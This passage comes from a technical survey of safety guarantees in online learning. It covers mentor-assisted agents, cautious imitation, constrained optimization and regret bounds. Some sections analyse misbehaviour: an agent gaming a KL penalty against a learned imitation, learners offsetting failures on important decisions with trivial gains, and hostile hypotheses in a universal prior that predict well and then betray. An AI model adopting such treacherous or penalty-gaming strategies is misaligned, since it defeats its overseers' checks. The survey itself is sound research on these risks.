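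In one dimension and over a million rounds, this gives about 32 for the action-based part and 32,000 for the state-based part, again with L = 1 and ignoring logarithms. The agent may lose about 3% of the reward, almost entirely because of the small chance that a mistake leaves it permanently in a bad state. The survival regret has to be subconstant because it is multiplied by T, so a constant value would give linear regret.

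A car that never leaves the garage avoids crashes, but it fails the survival guarantee because staying in the garage counts as a catastrophe under some definitions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that any algorithm meeting the guarantee also has sublinear regret in reward.

The algorithm's designers say it isn't ready for practical use. Choosing the finite set of policies takes a great deal of computation, and the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones. Nobody has such a detector. Starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

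An experiment suggests that it is hard for a trained agent to notice what is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is supposed to reach a coin but can learn a different goal that coincided with it during training. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance. But agents that decided when to ask based on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so it couldn't have signalled that the coin had moved.

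### Imitation that never exceeds the demonstrator

If the mentor is the standard, the agent could imitate the mentor. But an ordinary imitator that is slightly wrong about the mentor can cause something the mentor would never cause. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) limits this risk in environments that never reset, for a mentor who may act at random. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor what to do.

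Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 to the demonstrator turning left, and the remaining probability to turning right. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to choose with probability 0.3. If the first model is correct, the overall probability of turning left is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, compared with 0.7 for the demonstrator alone. As long as the correct model is in the set, an imitator that asks with probability q makes no action more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

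These factors multiply over time, and their product is at most e raised to the sum of all the values of q. If that sum is at most 10 on every path to a particular disaster, the imitator is at most about 22,000 times as likely to cause it as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's probability of causing the disaster is one in a billion, the imitator's is at most about 1 in 45,000. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the result, adds that the questions rapidly become rarer.

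Kosoy's agent has no such protection. Cohen asked her about a trap that the advisor enters with probability 10^(−9), and she confirmed that her theorem doesn't limit the agent's probability of entering it. This is because the third step of her algorithm treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it, and the agent may then take it every time. Kosoy replied that her result extends to advisors whose probability of an unsafe action is far below ε. She added that she needs stronger assumptions because her agent should perform nearly optimally, while the imitator only has to resemble the demonstrator.

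The imitator may have to ask its mentor a very large number of questions. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gives an example with 1,000 models and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On every decision, 999 models predict the same action and one predicts a different action. That one model is wrong on 999 of the decisions, but on the remaining decision it is the true model, and the action predicted by the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow as 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model, whereas prediction errors grow only as ln(1/w). Christiano guesses that w could be below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human.

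Cohen found this case implausible in the real world, because most wrong models would soon fail on ordinary observations. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for deterministic models that needs only about log(1/b) + b/w questions, where b is the total prior weight of the models that would try to cause harm. With b = 10^(−5) and w = 10^(−6), that is fewer than 30 questions instead of a million. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought b/w could easily be 2^100 or more.

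### Staying close to an imitation

Unlike an imitator, which has no goal of its own, the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) pursues reward, but pessimistically. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of plausible world models. A pessimistic agent explores little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while deferring less and less often. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. Plaut and colleagues point out that work of this type gives no regret bound on reward.

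A less demanding method is to train an agent for reward and penalize it for departing from an imitation of trusted behaviour. Developers commonly train language models this way. The usual penalty is the KL divergence. To compute it, divide the agent's probability of taking an action by the imitation's probability of taking it, take the logarithm, and average over the actions the agent might take. If the agent were compared with the trusted person instead of an imitation, the penalty would be infinite whenever the agent had any chance of taking an action that the person would never take.

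Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in 2024, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that this protection can fail when the comparison is with a learned imitation. The mixture bound from universal prediction shows why. A Bayesian imitator mixes many models of the person, including wrong ones. If an agent behaves exactly like a wrong model with weight w, its total penalty is at most ln(1/w), however long it runs. For a weight of 2^(−100), this limit is 69.3, or about 0.00007 per action over a million actions. The agent therefore gains by adopting the wrong model's behaviour if that behaviour earns even slightly more reward per action.

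The person may never have faced the new situation, so the data can't rule such models out. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the cautious imitator as the reference instead, because it gives no action more probability than the true demonstrator would. They acknowledge that existing systems were too weak to show the full failure, though an experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave the argument some support.

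### The mentor's own mistakes

An agent with no regret against its mentor has the mentor's faults. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions. The mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing one over 1,000 decisions, but an agent that copies the mentor perfectly for a million decisions has a 63% chance, even though its regret is zero. A level of care that is acceptable in one professional may be far too low for software that makes the same kind of decision in thousands of places at once. Plaut and colleagues argue that a mentor for high-stakes work should be safe almost always, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should automate the work.

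The agent also isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor. If the mentor earns 0.6 per round where 1 is possible, an agent with zero regret can miss out on 400,000 units of reward over a million rounds. This is hard to avoid in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, because the agent never observes rewards and so can't discover that another action gives a higher reward.

Kosoy's agent sees rewards and can greatly outperform its advisor, but the advisor must never enter a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, her earlier account of the idea, acknowledges that this requirement is unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for an AI system meant to prevent a catastrophe, since an advisor who met it could prevent the catastrophe without the AI.

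A later variant relaxes the condition. According to *New paper* (2019), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the agent can then avert catastrophes that the advisor couldn't. In one of Kosoy's examples, a catastrophe can strike in any round until somebody carries out the right plan, which is a string of n bits. The advisor searches for the plan at random but can recognize it when it sees it. With 30 bits and a danger of 1 in 24 million per round, the search takes on the order of a billion rounds, and the catastrophe almost certainly comes first. An agent that has narrowed the possibilities down to a few plans can write one out in 30 rounds and let the advisor, which still has to judge the plan correctly, decide whether to carry it out.

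## Should the comparators have to obey the safety rules in every round?

An agent that learns from a mentor takes its standard of safety from the mentor's behaviour. A designer who can write the safety rule down, for example as a limit on temperature or power use, can score it separately instead. In constrained online learning, the learner chooses an action x_t in each round and then sees two functions, a loss f_t and a constraint g_t. An action x is safe in round t if g_t(x) ≤ 0, and a positive value shows how far it exceeds the limit. The learner tries to keep its regret low, and also its total violation,

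Σ max(g_t(x_t), 0).

Comparators that ignored the safety rules would make a safe learner look bad, so they have to obey the rules too. The designer can require them to do so in every round or only on average over the whole game. Requiring safety only on average allows more comparators, including better ones, but in general no learner can match them.

### Comparators that are safe on average

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove this with a game that has two actions, here called bold and cautious. Each round is either calm or dangerous, and the learner finds out which only after acting. Each cell below lists the reward, then the penalty. The long-run average penalty must not exceed zero, and a negative penalty in one round offsets a positive one in another.

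| | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Cautious | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The adversary makes every round dangerous until the learner's share of bold actions falls to three quarters. It then adds an equal number of calm rounds and starts again. Suppose the learner is bold for 750 dangerous rounds and cautious for 250. After the 1,000 calm rounds that follow, the learner has earned at most 1,500. A comparator that was always bold would have earned 2,000, with an average penalty of zero.

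Staying bold doesn't help the learner, because the dangerous rounds would then never end and its average penalty would stay above 0.5. The comparator's penalty of 1,000 in the first half is acceptable only because 1,000 calm rounds followed, and the learner had no way to know that they would. Mannor and colleagues prove that at the end of every such cycle, the learner's average reward is at most 7/8 of the comparator's, however long the game lasts.

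The most a learner can guarantee in this game is an average reward of 1 minus the share of dangerous rounds, or 0.5 when half the rounds are dangerous. But if the penalty depends only on the learner's action, as when each action uses a known amount of fuel, the learner can match the best average-safe comparator in the long run.

### Comparators that are safe in every round

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, compare the learner only with fixed actions that are safe in every round, and assume that at least one exists. Actions come from a convex set of diameter D, and the losses and constraints are convex functions with slopes of at most G. The adversary may otherwise choose them as it likes, even in response to the learner's past actions. Over T rounds, the algorithm guarantees

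regret ≤ 2GD(√T + 1)

total violation ≤ 4GD √T ln(4T + 2).

With G = D = 1, no action can exceed the limit by more than 1 in a round. Over a million rounds, regret is then at most 2,002, or about 0.002 per round on average, and total violation is at most about 61,000, or about 0.06 per round.

The algorithm uses gradient descent, which moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss. It applies this to a combined loss,

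f_t(x) + λe^(λQ) max(g_t(x), 0),

where Q is the total violation so far in units of 2GD, and λ = 1/(2√T). The more the learner has broken the rule, the more weight it gives to safety. In a game of a million rounds, safety starts with 1/2,000 of the weight of the loss, and the two weights become equal only when the total violation reaches about 30,000.

A comparator that is safe in every round pays nothing for the constraint. If we also measure regret in units of 2GD, the standard regret bound for gradient descent on the combined loss therefore gives

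½e^(λQ) + regret ≤ √T + 1.

Since the exponential is never negative, regret is at most √T + 1. The losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2 in these units, so regret is at least −T/2. This limits the exponential to about T, and Q to about 2√T ln T. If a comparator broke the rule in some rounds, its penalties would appear on the right-hand side of the inequality, multiplied by the same growing weight, and these bounds would no longer follow.

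The narrower class can be a much weaker standard. In the game of Mannor and colleagues, if we count expected penalties, the best comparator that is safe in every round is bold with probability 1/2. When half the rounds are dangerous, it earns 0.25 per round, compared with 1 for the comparator that is always bold and 0.5 for the best guarantee Mannor and colleagues found. If no action is safe in every round, the class is empty and the theorem gives no guarantee.

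In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) propose an intermediate class of comparators, which must stay within the budget over every window of K rounds. Sinha and Vaze study this condition for problems that have constraints but no losses. If some action meets the condition, their learner keeps its total violation over T rounds, after cancellation, to order √(KT). Ignoring constants, for a million rounds this is 1,000 when K = 1 and 100,000 when K = 10,000. When K is close to T, the bound is also close to T and guarantees almost nothing.

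Sinha and Vaze also train a small neural network on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent, with fraud detection as the constraint. The network reaches an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because a neural network's loss is generally not convex.

### Less violation

Sinha and Vaze prove that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation below order √T if actions have at least as many dimensions as the game has rounds. With fewer dimensions, an algorithm can achieve much less violation.

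Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, give an algorithm that stores every past constraint and, after each gradient step, moves to the nearest action that satisfies all of them. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, prove that in two dimensions this algorithm's total violation is at most 4GD T^(1/3), with regret still of order √T. Over a million rounds, that is 400, compared with 61,000 for the earlier algorithm. In the proof, each violation reveals a constraint that cuts a piece off the region not yet ruled out as unsafe, which reduces the region's area or perimeter, and both are finite.

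Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the violation in two dimensions never exceeds a constant, but they disproved this a few months later in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026). They construct a case where this algorithm's violation in d dimensions is of order T^((d−1)/(2d)), which is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and approaches √T as d grows. They also cite another 2026 result, that the violation is at most of order √T in any number of dimensions.

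A learner can also reduce violation by accepting more regret. In *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2025) obtain regret of order T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), for any β between 1/2 and 1. With β = 3/4 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for violation, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions.

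### Whether violations cancel

The average penalty of Mannor and colleagues lets safe rounds make up for unsafe ones, while the total violation of Sinha and Vaze counts only the unsafe rounds. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, square each violation before adding it up, so that large ones count for more. The three measures can rank the same records very differently, as these examples over 10,000 rounds show:

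| Record | Total with cancellation | Total violation | Total squared violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 1 above and 1 below the limit | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 above the limit in 100 rounds, otherwise at the limit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 above the limit in one round, otherwise at the limit | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Cancellation makes sense when the limit is a budget, as in Mannor and colleagues' example of a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average power consumption down. It doesn't make sense for a boiler that bursts above a certain pressure, because low pressure the next day doesn't repair the boiler. Even the total violation without cancellation is a poor measure for the boiler, since it treats a hundred small excesses as no better than one enormous excess with the same total. Limiting the sum of squared violations is better in this respect, because no single violation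 can then exceed the square root of the limit.

None of these totals guarantees that a particular round will be safe. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), which concerns deadlines for delivering fresh data, points out that an algorithm whose total violation stays below a constant can still miss a deadline. Its own algorithm chooses only from the actions that are safe in the current round, so it needs that set before it acts. If the constraint is revealed only afterwards, the learner has to anticipate it. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) assumes that constraints change slowly and achieves zero violation. One of its regret bounds is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in losses and constraints over all T rounds. With V = 1, this is about 10,000 over a million rounds.

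### A known policy as a second comparator

A safety rule can also be defined relative to another policy. In conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, a learner with bandit feedback has a known default policy. After every round, the learner's total reward must be at least a fixed share of what the default would have earned by then. Suppose the default earns 0.5 in every round and the share is 90%. An untested action might earn nothing, so the learner has to follow the default for nine rounds before it can risk the first test. After that, it can have at most one failed test in every ten rounds. Good rounds can offset bad ones here too, but only if they come first, whereas the bold comparator in the game above relied on calm rounds that hadn't happened yet.

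*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* measures regret against both the best action and a safe reference, which is a fixed action or a fixed mix of actions. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, sees the losses of all A actions in every round and doesn't need to know T. Up to constants, the paper proves three bounds:

- Regret against the reference is at most log² T in any environment.
- Regret against the best action is at most √(T log A) × log² T if the adversary's reactions to the learner are limited to order √T in total.
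- Regret against the best action is at most (log A × log² T)/Δ if the rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the best action's average loss is lower than any other's by at least Δ.

The algorithm gives a share α of its decisions to Hedge and the rest to the reference. It sets a ceiling on Hedge's regret, say 64, and starts with α = 1/64. Hedge can then fall at most 64 units behind the reference, which puts the algorithm at most 1 unit behind. The algorithm doubles α only once the reference is more than 128 units behind the best action. By then Hedge is more than 64 units ahead of the reference, so the algorithm has gained about 1. At the new α it can lose 2, which would leave it about 1 behind the reference. If it gains 2 instead, it is about 3 ahead and can double α again, with a possible loss of 4, so it is never much more than 1 behind. If Hedge's regret exceeds the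 ceiling, the algorithm raises the ceiling to at least twice its old value and restarts with a small α. These restarts, and small corrections at each doubling of α, bring the proven bound on the algorithm's shortfall against the reference to order log² T.

The logarithms matter over realistic numbers of rounds. With ten actions, a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the learner's regret bound against the reference is 191, while ordinary Hedge already guarantees regret of at most 1,073 against every action. But the learner's adversarial bound against the best action is about 290,000, or 0.29 per round, so on paper the learner gives up a lot for a modest gain in protection.

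COMPASS-Hedge performed better in tests than these figures suggest. On daily data for S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, it stayed close both to Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight, and to SPY, a fund that tracks the whole market. Two versions of Hedge had substantial regret against both. In a simulated game against a strategic opponent, COMPASS-Hedge's average regret went to zero whether the reference was good or bad, whereas always following the reference could lead to linear regret. In these results, "safe" means only that the learner's total loss is not much higher than the reference's.

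### Falling back on a safe policy

COMPASS-Hedge assumes that actions have no lasting effects. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a known policy in Markov decision processes, which allow for such effects. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns over many episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Every action can have a safety cost as well as a reward, and both count for less at later steps. The expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. The known policy meets this budget but may earn little reward.

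1. Before each step, the policy that SOOPER is learning proposes an action.
2. SOOPER adds the cost so far in this episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes this action and the known policy acts from then on.
3. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise the known policy acts instead.

If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the action is allowed when the estimated further cost is 5, but the known policy takes over when the estimate is 7. SOOPER trains the new policy inside a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the known policy would have to take over. The final reward is a low estimate of what the known policy would earn from that point, so the new policy learns to avoid these takeovers where it can safely earn more.

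Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the constraint on expected cost. Over N episodes, the regret against the best policy that also meets the constraint is at most of order Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. For this bound to be sublinear, Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7), which is only about 7 for a million episodes. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known constants, a model whose stated uncertainty is correct, and a known policy that can safely take over from any state.

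In experiments, SOOPER starts from policies trained in an inaccurate simulator and stays within the budget on all five simulated tasks. Wendl and colleagues also train it on a real remote-controlled race car that must reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, SOOPER satisfies the constraint throughout training and ends with about twice the reward of the known policy.

Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work, along with limits on the probability of entering particular states. Both gaps matter where a single accident is unacceptable. A policy with a safety cost of zero in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the remaining 1% averages 10 per episode, so it meets a budget of 10.

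## Can a learner with low regret fail on the decisions that matter most?

A safety budget that holds on average lets an agent concentrate its unsafe behavior in a few episodes, and a regret bound lets a learner do the same with its mistakes. In his 2015 essay on Arbital, Christiano describes an extreme case in which we know only that a predictor does as well in total as any strategy a human could carry out. The data contain a trivial detail that looks random to people but that the predictor can partly foresee. Each time the predictor gets this detail right, it earns a "point" that can later offset a completely wrong answer to an important question.

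Suppose a million predictions concern the trivial detail and 10,000 are important:

| | Human's loss | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 trivial predictions | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 important predictions | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A predictor that gains 0.01 on each trivial prediction can fail on every important one and still have zero regret. Even without that gain, a learner can fail on many important questions and stay within its regret bound. With 1,000 human strategies as experts, Hedge's bound over these 1,010,000 rounds is 1,868, so a learner with no special skill at the trivial predictions could get nearly a fifth of the important questions wrong without violating it.

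Christiano calls this "very unnatural behavior", and Hedge has no mechanism for planning it. But a learner could behave this way without planning to. For example, a small neural network trained to reduce its total loss might use most of its capacity on the million frequent predictions and do badly on the rare ones.

A designer who can tell which questions are important can give them more weight. With a weight of 100, the gain of 10,000 offsets only 100 failures. Hedge's bound becomes √((ln N)/2 × the sum of the squared weights), which allows another 187. Raising the weight further barely lowers the 187, because even if the trivial predictions had zero weight, the bound on n important ones would be √((n ln N)/2). With 1,000 experts, it takes 345 important questions to bring the bound on their average excess loss down to 10%. For a single important question, the bound is 1.9, which guarantees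 nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

### A comparator built from the learner

Christiano proposes comparing the predictor with every simple modification of itself. He suggests using the class of all strategies that humans could carry out while consulting the predictor, or all linear predictors that use its output as an extra input. In the example, a team that follows the predictor on trivial questions and the human on important ones loses 40,000. The predictor's regret against this team is 10,000, so a learner with low regret against the class can't behave like this predictor. Christiano nevertheless calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

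The standard sounds circular, since any change to the learner also changes its comparators. Yet learners can meet standards of this kind, and low swap regret is one of them. The general notion is Φ-regret, where Φ is a set of modifications. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) explains that a learner has low Φ-regret if no consistent modification of its past behaviour would have reduced its loss much. If p_t is the learner's mix of actions in round t, its regret against a modification φ is

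Σ (loss of p_t − loss of φ(p_t)).

When Φ contains only the rules that always play one fixed action, this is external regret. When it contains every rule for replacing actions, it is swap regret. A learner can keep it low with Hedge:

1. Use the modifications as Hedge's experts, and average them according to Hedge's current weights.
2. Find a mix of actions p that the average modification leaves unchanged, and play it.
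3. Charge each modification φ the loss of φ(p), and update the weights.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and Hedge gives a weight of 0.2 to "replace A with B", 0.6 to "replace B with A" and 0.2 to "change nothing". The learner then plays A with probability 0.75, because the average modification moves 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 from A to B and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 back, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The learner's loss therefore equals Hedge's loss, so Hedge's bound holds against every modification. With ten actions there are 10^10 replacement rules, and the regret bound over a million rounds is 3,393, compared with 1,073 for external regret. Hartline notes that vanishing swap regret implies vanishing external regret.

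Regret bounds can be tighter for simple rules that modify the learner's actions. *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret* (2025) measures a rule's simplicity by how many actions it sends to the same replacement and how many it leaves unchanged. *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (2025) reports a bound that grows as √(cT) in long games, ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of rounds. The value of c is 1 for a rule that always plays the same action or changes only one action, and at most the number of actions for any other rule.

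Swap regret doesn't solve Christiano's problem, however, because a replacement rule depends only on the learner's answer, not on the question. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the predictor answers "yes" to half of the important questions and half of the trivial ones. Replacing "yes" with "no" would correct 5,000 important answers and 20,000 trivial ones, but it would also make 480,000 correct answers wrong. The modification needs to distinguish important questions from trivial ones.

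If a person can make this distinction, a designer can run Hedge on two experts, the old predictor and the team. They differ only on the 10,000 important questions, so with a suitable learning rate Hedge's expected loss is at most 59 above the team's. This protects against the old predictor's failures, but the standard now applies to the combined system, which has its own modifications. To meet the standard in full, the learner would need an output that the average modification leaves unchanged. Such an output is easy to compute for two actions, but there is no obvious way to compute one when the outputs are long reports and the modifications are whatever people might do after reading them. The team also has no advantage on important questions that people can't answer better than the predictor.

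### Guarantees for chosen subsequences

Another way to stop a learner from offsetting important failures with trivial gains is to measure its regret separately over different sets of rounds. In the sleeping experts model, an expert may abstain in some rounds, and the learner's regret against it counts only the rounds in which it was active. If an expert is active only on important questions, the learner's performance on trivial ones doesn't affect its regret against that expert.

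*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) applies sleeping experts to decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, where one person can belong to several groups. The method makes a copy of each prediction rule for each group, active only for that group's members, and another copy that is always active. With N copies in all, the regret on a group with T(g) members is of order √(T(g) ln N), and the regret over all T decisions is of order √(T ln N).

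In Christiano's example, 1,000 experts need 2,000 copies. If we ignore constants, the learner's excess loss on the 10,000 important questions is at most 276, or 2.8%. With only 100 important questions, the bound would be 28, and with seven or fewer, the bound would exceed the number of questions.

Training a separate learner for every combination of groups is simpler than using sleeping experts, but 20 overlapping groups can have about a million combinations, most with hardly any data. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove that splitting the data this way performs poorly when there are many groups, whereas with sleeping experts the number of groups enters the error bound only through a logarithm. Their predictor, trained on n independent examples, has an excess error of order √(ln(number of rules × number of groups)/(nP))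 on a group that makes up a share P of the population. With 1,000 rules, 100 groups and a million examples, this is 3.4% for a group with 10,000 examples and 34% for a group with 100, ignoring constants.

The same predictor can do much better if one rule is clearly the best for the group. The square root then disappears, and the two figures fall to about 0.1% and 12%. This happens if, in each part of the group whose members belong to exactly the same groups, the best rule beats by a fixed margin every rule that differs from it. Sun and colleagues show that a margin across the group as a whole is not enough.

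*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) uses a single definition of regret on subsequences of rounds to cover groups, sleeping experts and all contiguous time intervals. A subsequence can also depend on the learner's own action, so a designer could measure regret separately over all rounds in which an agent recommends deleting data, whatever the question was.

All these accounts need feedback, which can be one-sided for important decisions. A bank learns whether a customer would repay only if it grants the loan. One of Blum and Lykouris's algorithms for this case has regret of order T^(1/6) √T(g) on a group g that appears in T(g) of the T rounds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 for a group of 10,000, but 100 for a group of 100, which guarantees nothing because the bound is as large as the group. Guarantees for overlapping groups also depend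 on how errors are scored. Suppose each group is scored by the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. A person then counts for more in a group with few similar cases than in a group with many. Blum and Lykouris prove that in some cases no single rule can then do well on two overlapping groups, even if each has a good rule of its own.

The main limitation is that somebody has to specify the groups. Blum and Lykouris allow new experts to join later, for instance after someone notices that a group is doing badly, but the guarantee for those experts covers only the rounds after they join. The original problem also remains within each group, since a learner can fail on the ten questions that matter most and make up for it by doing slightly better than the comparator on 9,990 fairly important ones.

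### Unused regret

Christiano returned to this problem in a later exchange about training AI systems with the help of other AI systems. A critic pointed out that if a model's total regret is 1,000 below the proven bound, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Asking the model the same question a few times wouldn't establish the right answer, because all its answers could be wrong.

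Christiano replied that he relies only on the average. Over any long sequence, the learner does almost as well on average as any model in the comparator class. If the learner could fail 1,000 times, running the task 1,001 times guarantees at least one good result, and those runs would probably still be a small part of training. This suits the task he had in mind, searching for inputs that make another model behave dangerously. If one search in ten fails, the others can still find the input. When nobody can recognize the right answer, a majority vote needs 2,001 runs to outweigh 1,000 failures.

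The critic then asked what would happen if the missing errors came after deployment, when AI systems act much faster than people can correct them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine learning system. He hoped to reduce the human part of training to very simple questions, or to eliminate it, and put the chance of this at more than 50% if his overall method works at all. Repetition also requires a decision that can wait. A system can test a model 1,001 times before release, but it can't take an irreversible action 1,001 times and keep the best result.

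### Hypotheses that predict well to gain influence

A large enough comparator class contains predictors that predict well until an important decision and then fail on it, and a mixture gives them substantial weight as long as they predict well. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces this worry to a 2016 blog post by Christiano, and Mark Xu restates it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, the mixture that favours shorter programs.

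1. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple physics, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
2. The beings realize that people elsewhere may be using a mixture of all programs to make decisions, and that some part of their own universe may serve as one program's output.
3. They arrange the likely parts to match the data those people will see, so their program keeps its weight in the mixture.
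4. When a prediction will influence an important decision, they give the answer that serves their own aims.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use where this would be especially damaging. People ask the mixture to predict what a person would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and they immediately make a decision based on the prediction. They discover the error only a year later, when they see what the person actually wrote.

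The mixture bound permits such betrayals. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the hostile one is 990 bits. While both predict perfectly, the hostile program has 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. If it then confidently predicts the wrong answer, the mixture assigns the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000, for a log loss of about 10 bits. The hostile program loses its weight at once, but the bound of about 1,000 bits allows 100 betrayals of this size by different programs.

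The argument works only if the hostile program is about as short as the honest one, or shorter. A program that copies the honest one but gives a false prediction on a certain date needs extra code to specify that date. If that code takes 20 bits, the program has about a millionth of the honest program's weight and can hardly affect the prediction. Christiano thinks hostile programs can avoid this disadvantage because an honest program also needs many bits to pick out one particular camera in a vast universe. The beings can instead aim for the data streams that people use for important decisions.

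A critic objects that the beings can't see which part of their universe is the output. If the program has 80 output instructions, and each is equally likely to be any of three, the beings face 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replies under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that they can cover many possibilities at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras, arranging star-sized clumps of matter, or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. He argues that far more output rules would read one of these signals than an ordinary camera on Earth. He concedes that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier, in a less eventful world, but considers this minor.

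*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't run it to find out what it predicts. But the people they want to influence can't run it either, so in practice the worry is about computable approximations that include programs complex enough to contain such beings.

Cole Wyeth used to doubt that this was an attack at all. He thought that if good reasoning gives some probability to being in a simulation whose creators interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains why he has partly changed his mind. The dispute is about the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, so the argument shows that a regret bound would permit hostile predictors, but not that they would dominate the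 mixture.

One defence is for the learner to ask a person whenever hypotheses that have done well disagree, as the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues does. In the example, the learner would have to include the honest program in this comparison, even though that program has only a thousandth of the hostile one's weight. Including hypotheses with so little weight can require a great many questions.

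### Low-stakes decisions

Total regret is a suitable measure if no small set of decisions matters much. Christiano calls this setting low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) and defines it with two numbers.

- Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned system, one that acts as its designers intend, makes every later decision. The stakes ρ are the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs.
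- The latency k is the number of rounds before the system has learned from its latest data.

The goal is to keep total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. Suppose a decision can do at most $100 of damage (ρ) and retraining takes ten rounds (k). Over a million decisions (T), the permitted shortfall is about $1 million, or an average of $1 per decision, ignoring constants. If a single decision can do $1 billion of damage and the other values stay the same, the permitted shortfall is about $10 trillion.

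This definition assigns irreversible damage to the decision that causes it. If an action leads into a trap, even an aligned system can't recover, so the whole loss appears in U_t for that action. The losses from individual decisions add up to the total shortfall. Suppose aligned decisions throughout would yield 100. The agent's first decision lowers this to 98, the second changes nothing, and the third lowers it to 97. The total shortfall of 3 is the sum of 2, 0 and 1. A measure that restarted the comparator from the agent's own state and counted only immediate rewards would miss most of the damage.

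If the training signal measured U_t perfectly, losses were convex and the comparator were fixed, continued training would be enough to reach the goal, because gradient descent would then have a regret bound of the required size. But neural network losses aren't convex, and Christiano's comparator, the aligned version of the current model, changes as the model learns. He still expects a similar bound if training can find the aligned model about as easily as the unaligned one, but he gives only a heuristic argument for this. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute the true utilities, partly because some effects appear only years later.

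A system can still cause harm when the stakes are low. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps. Conditions could still deteriorate badly if people didn't understand the individual steps.

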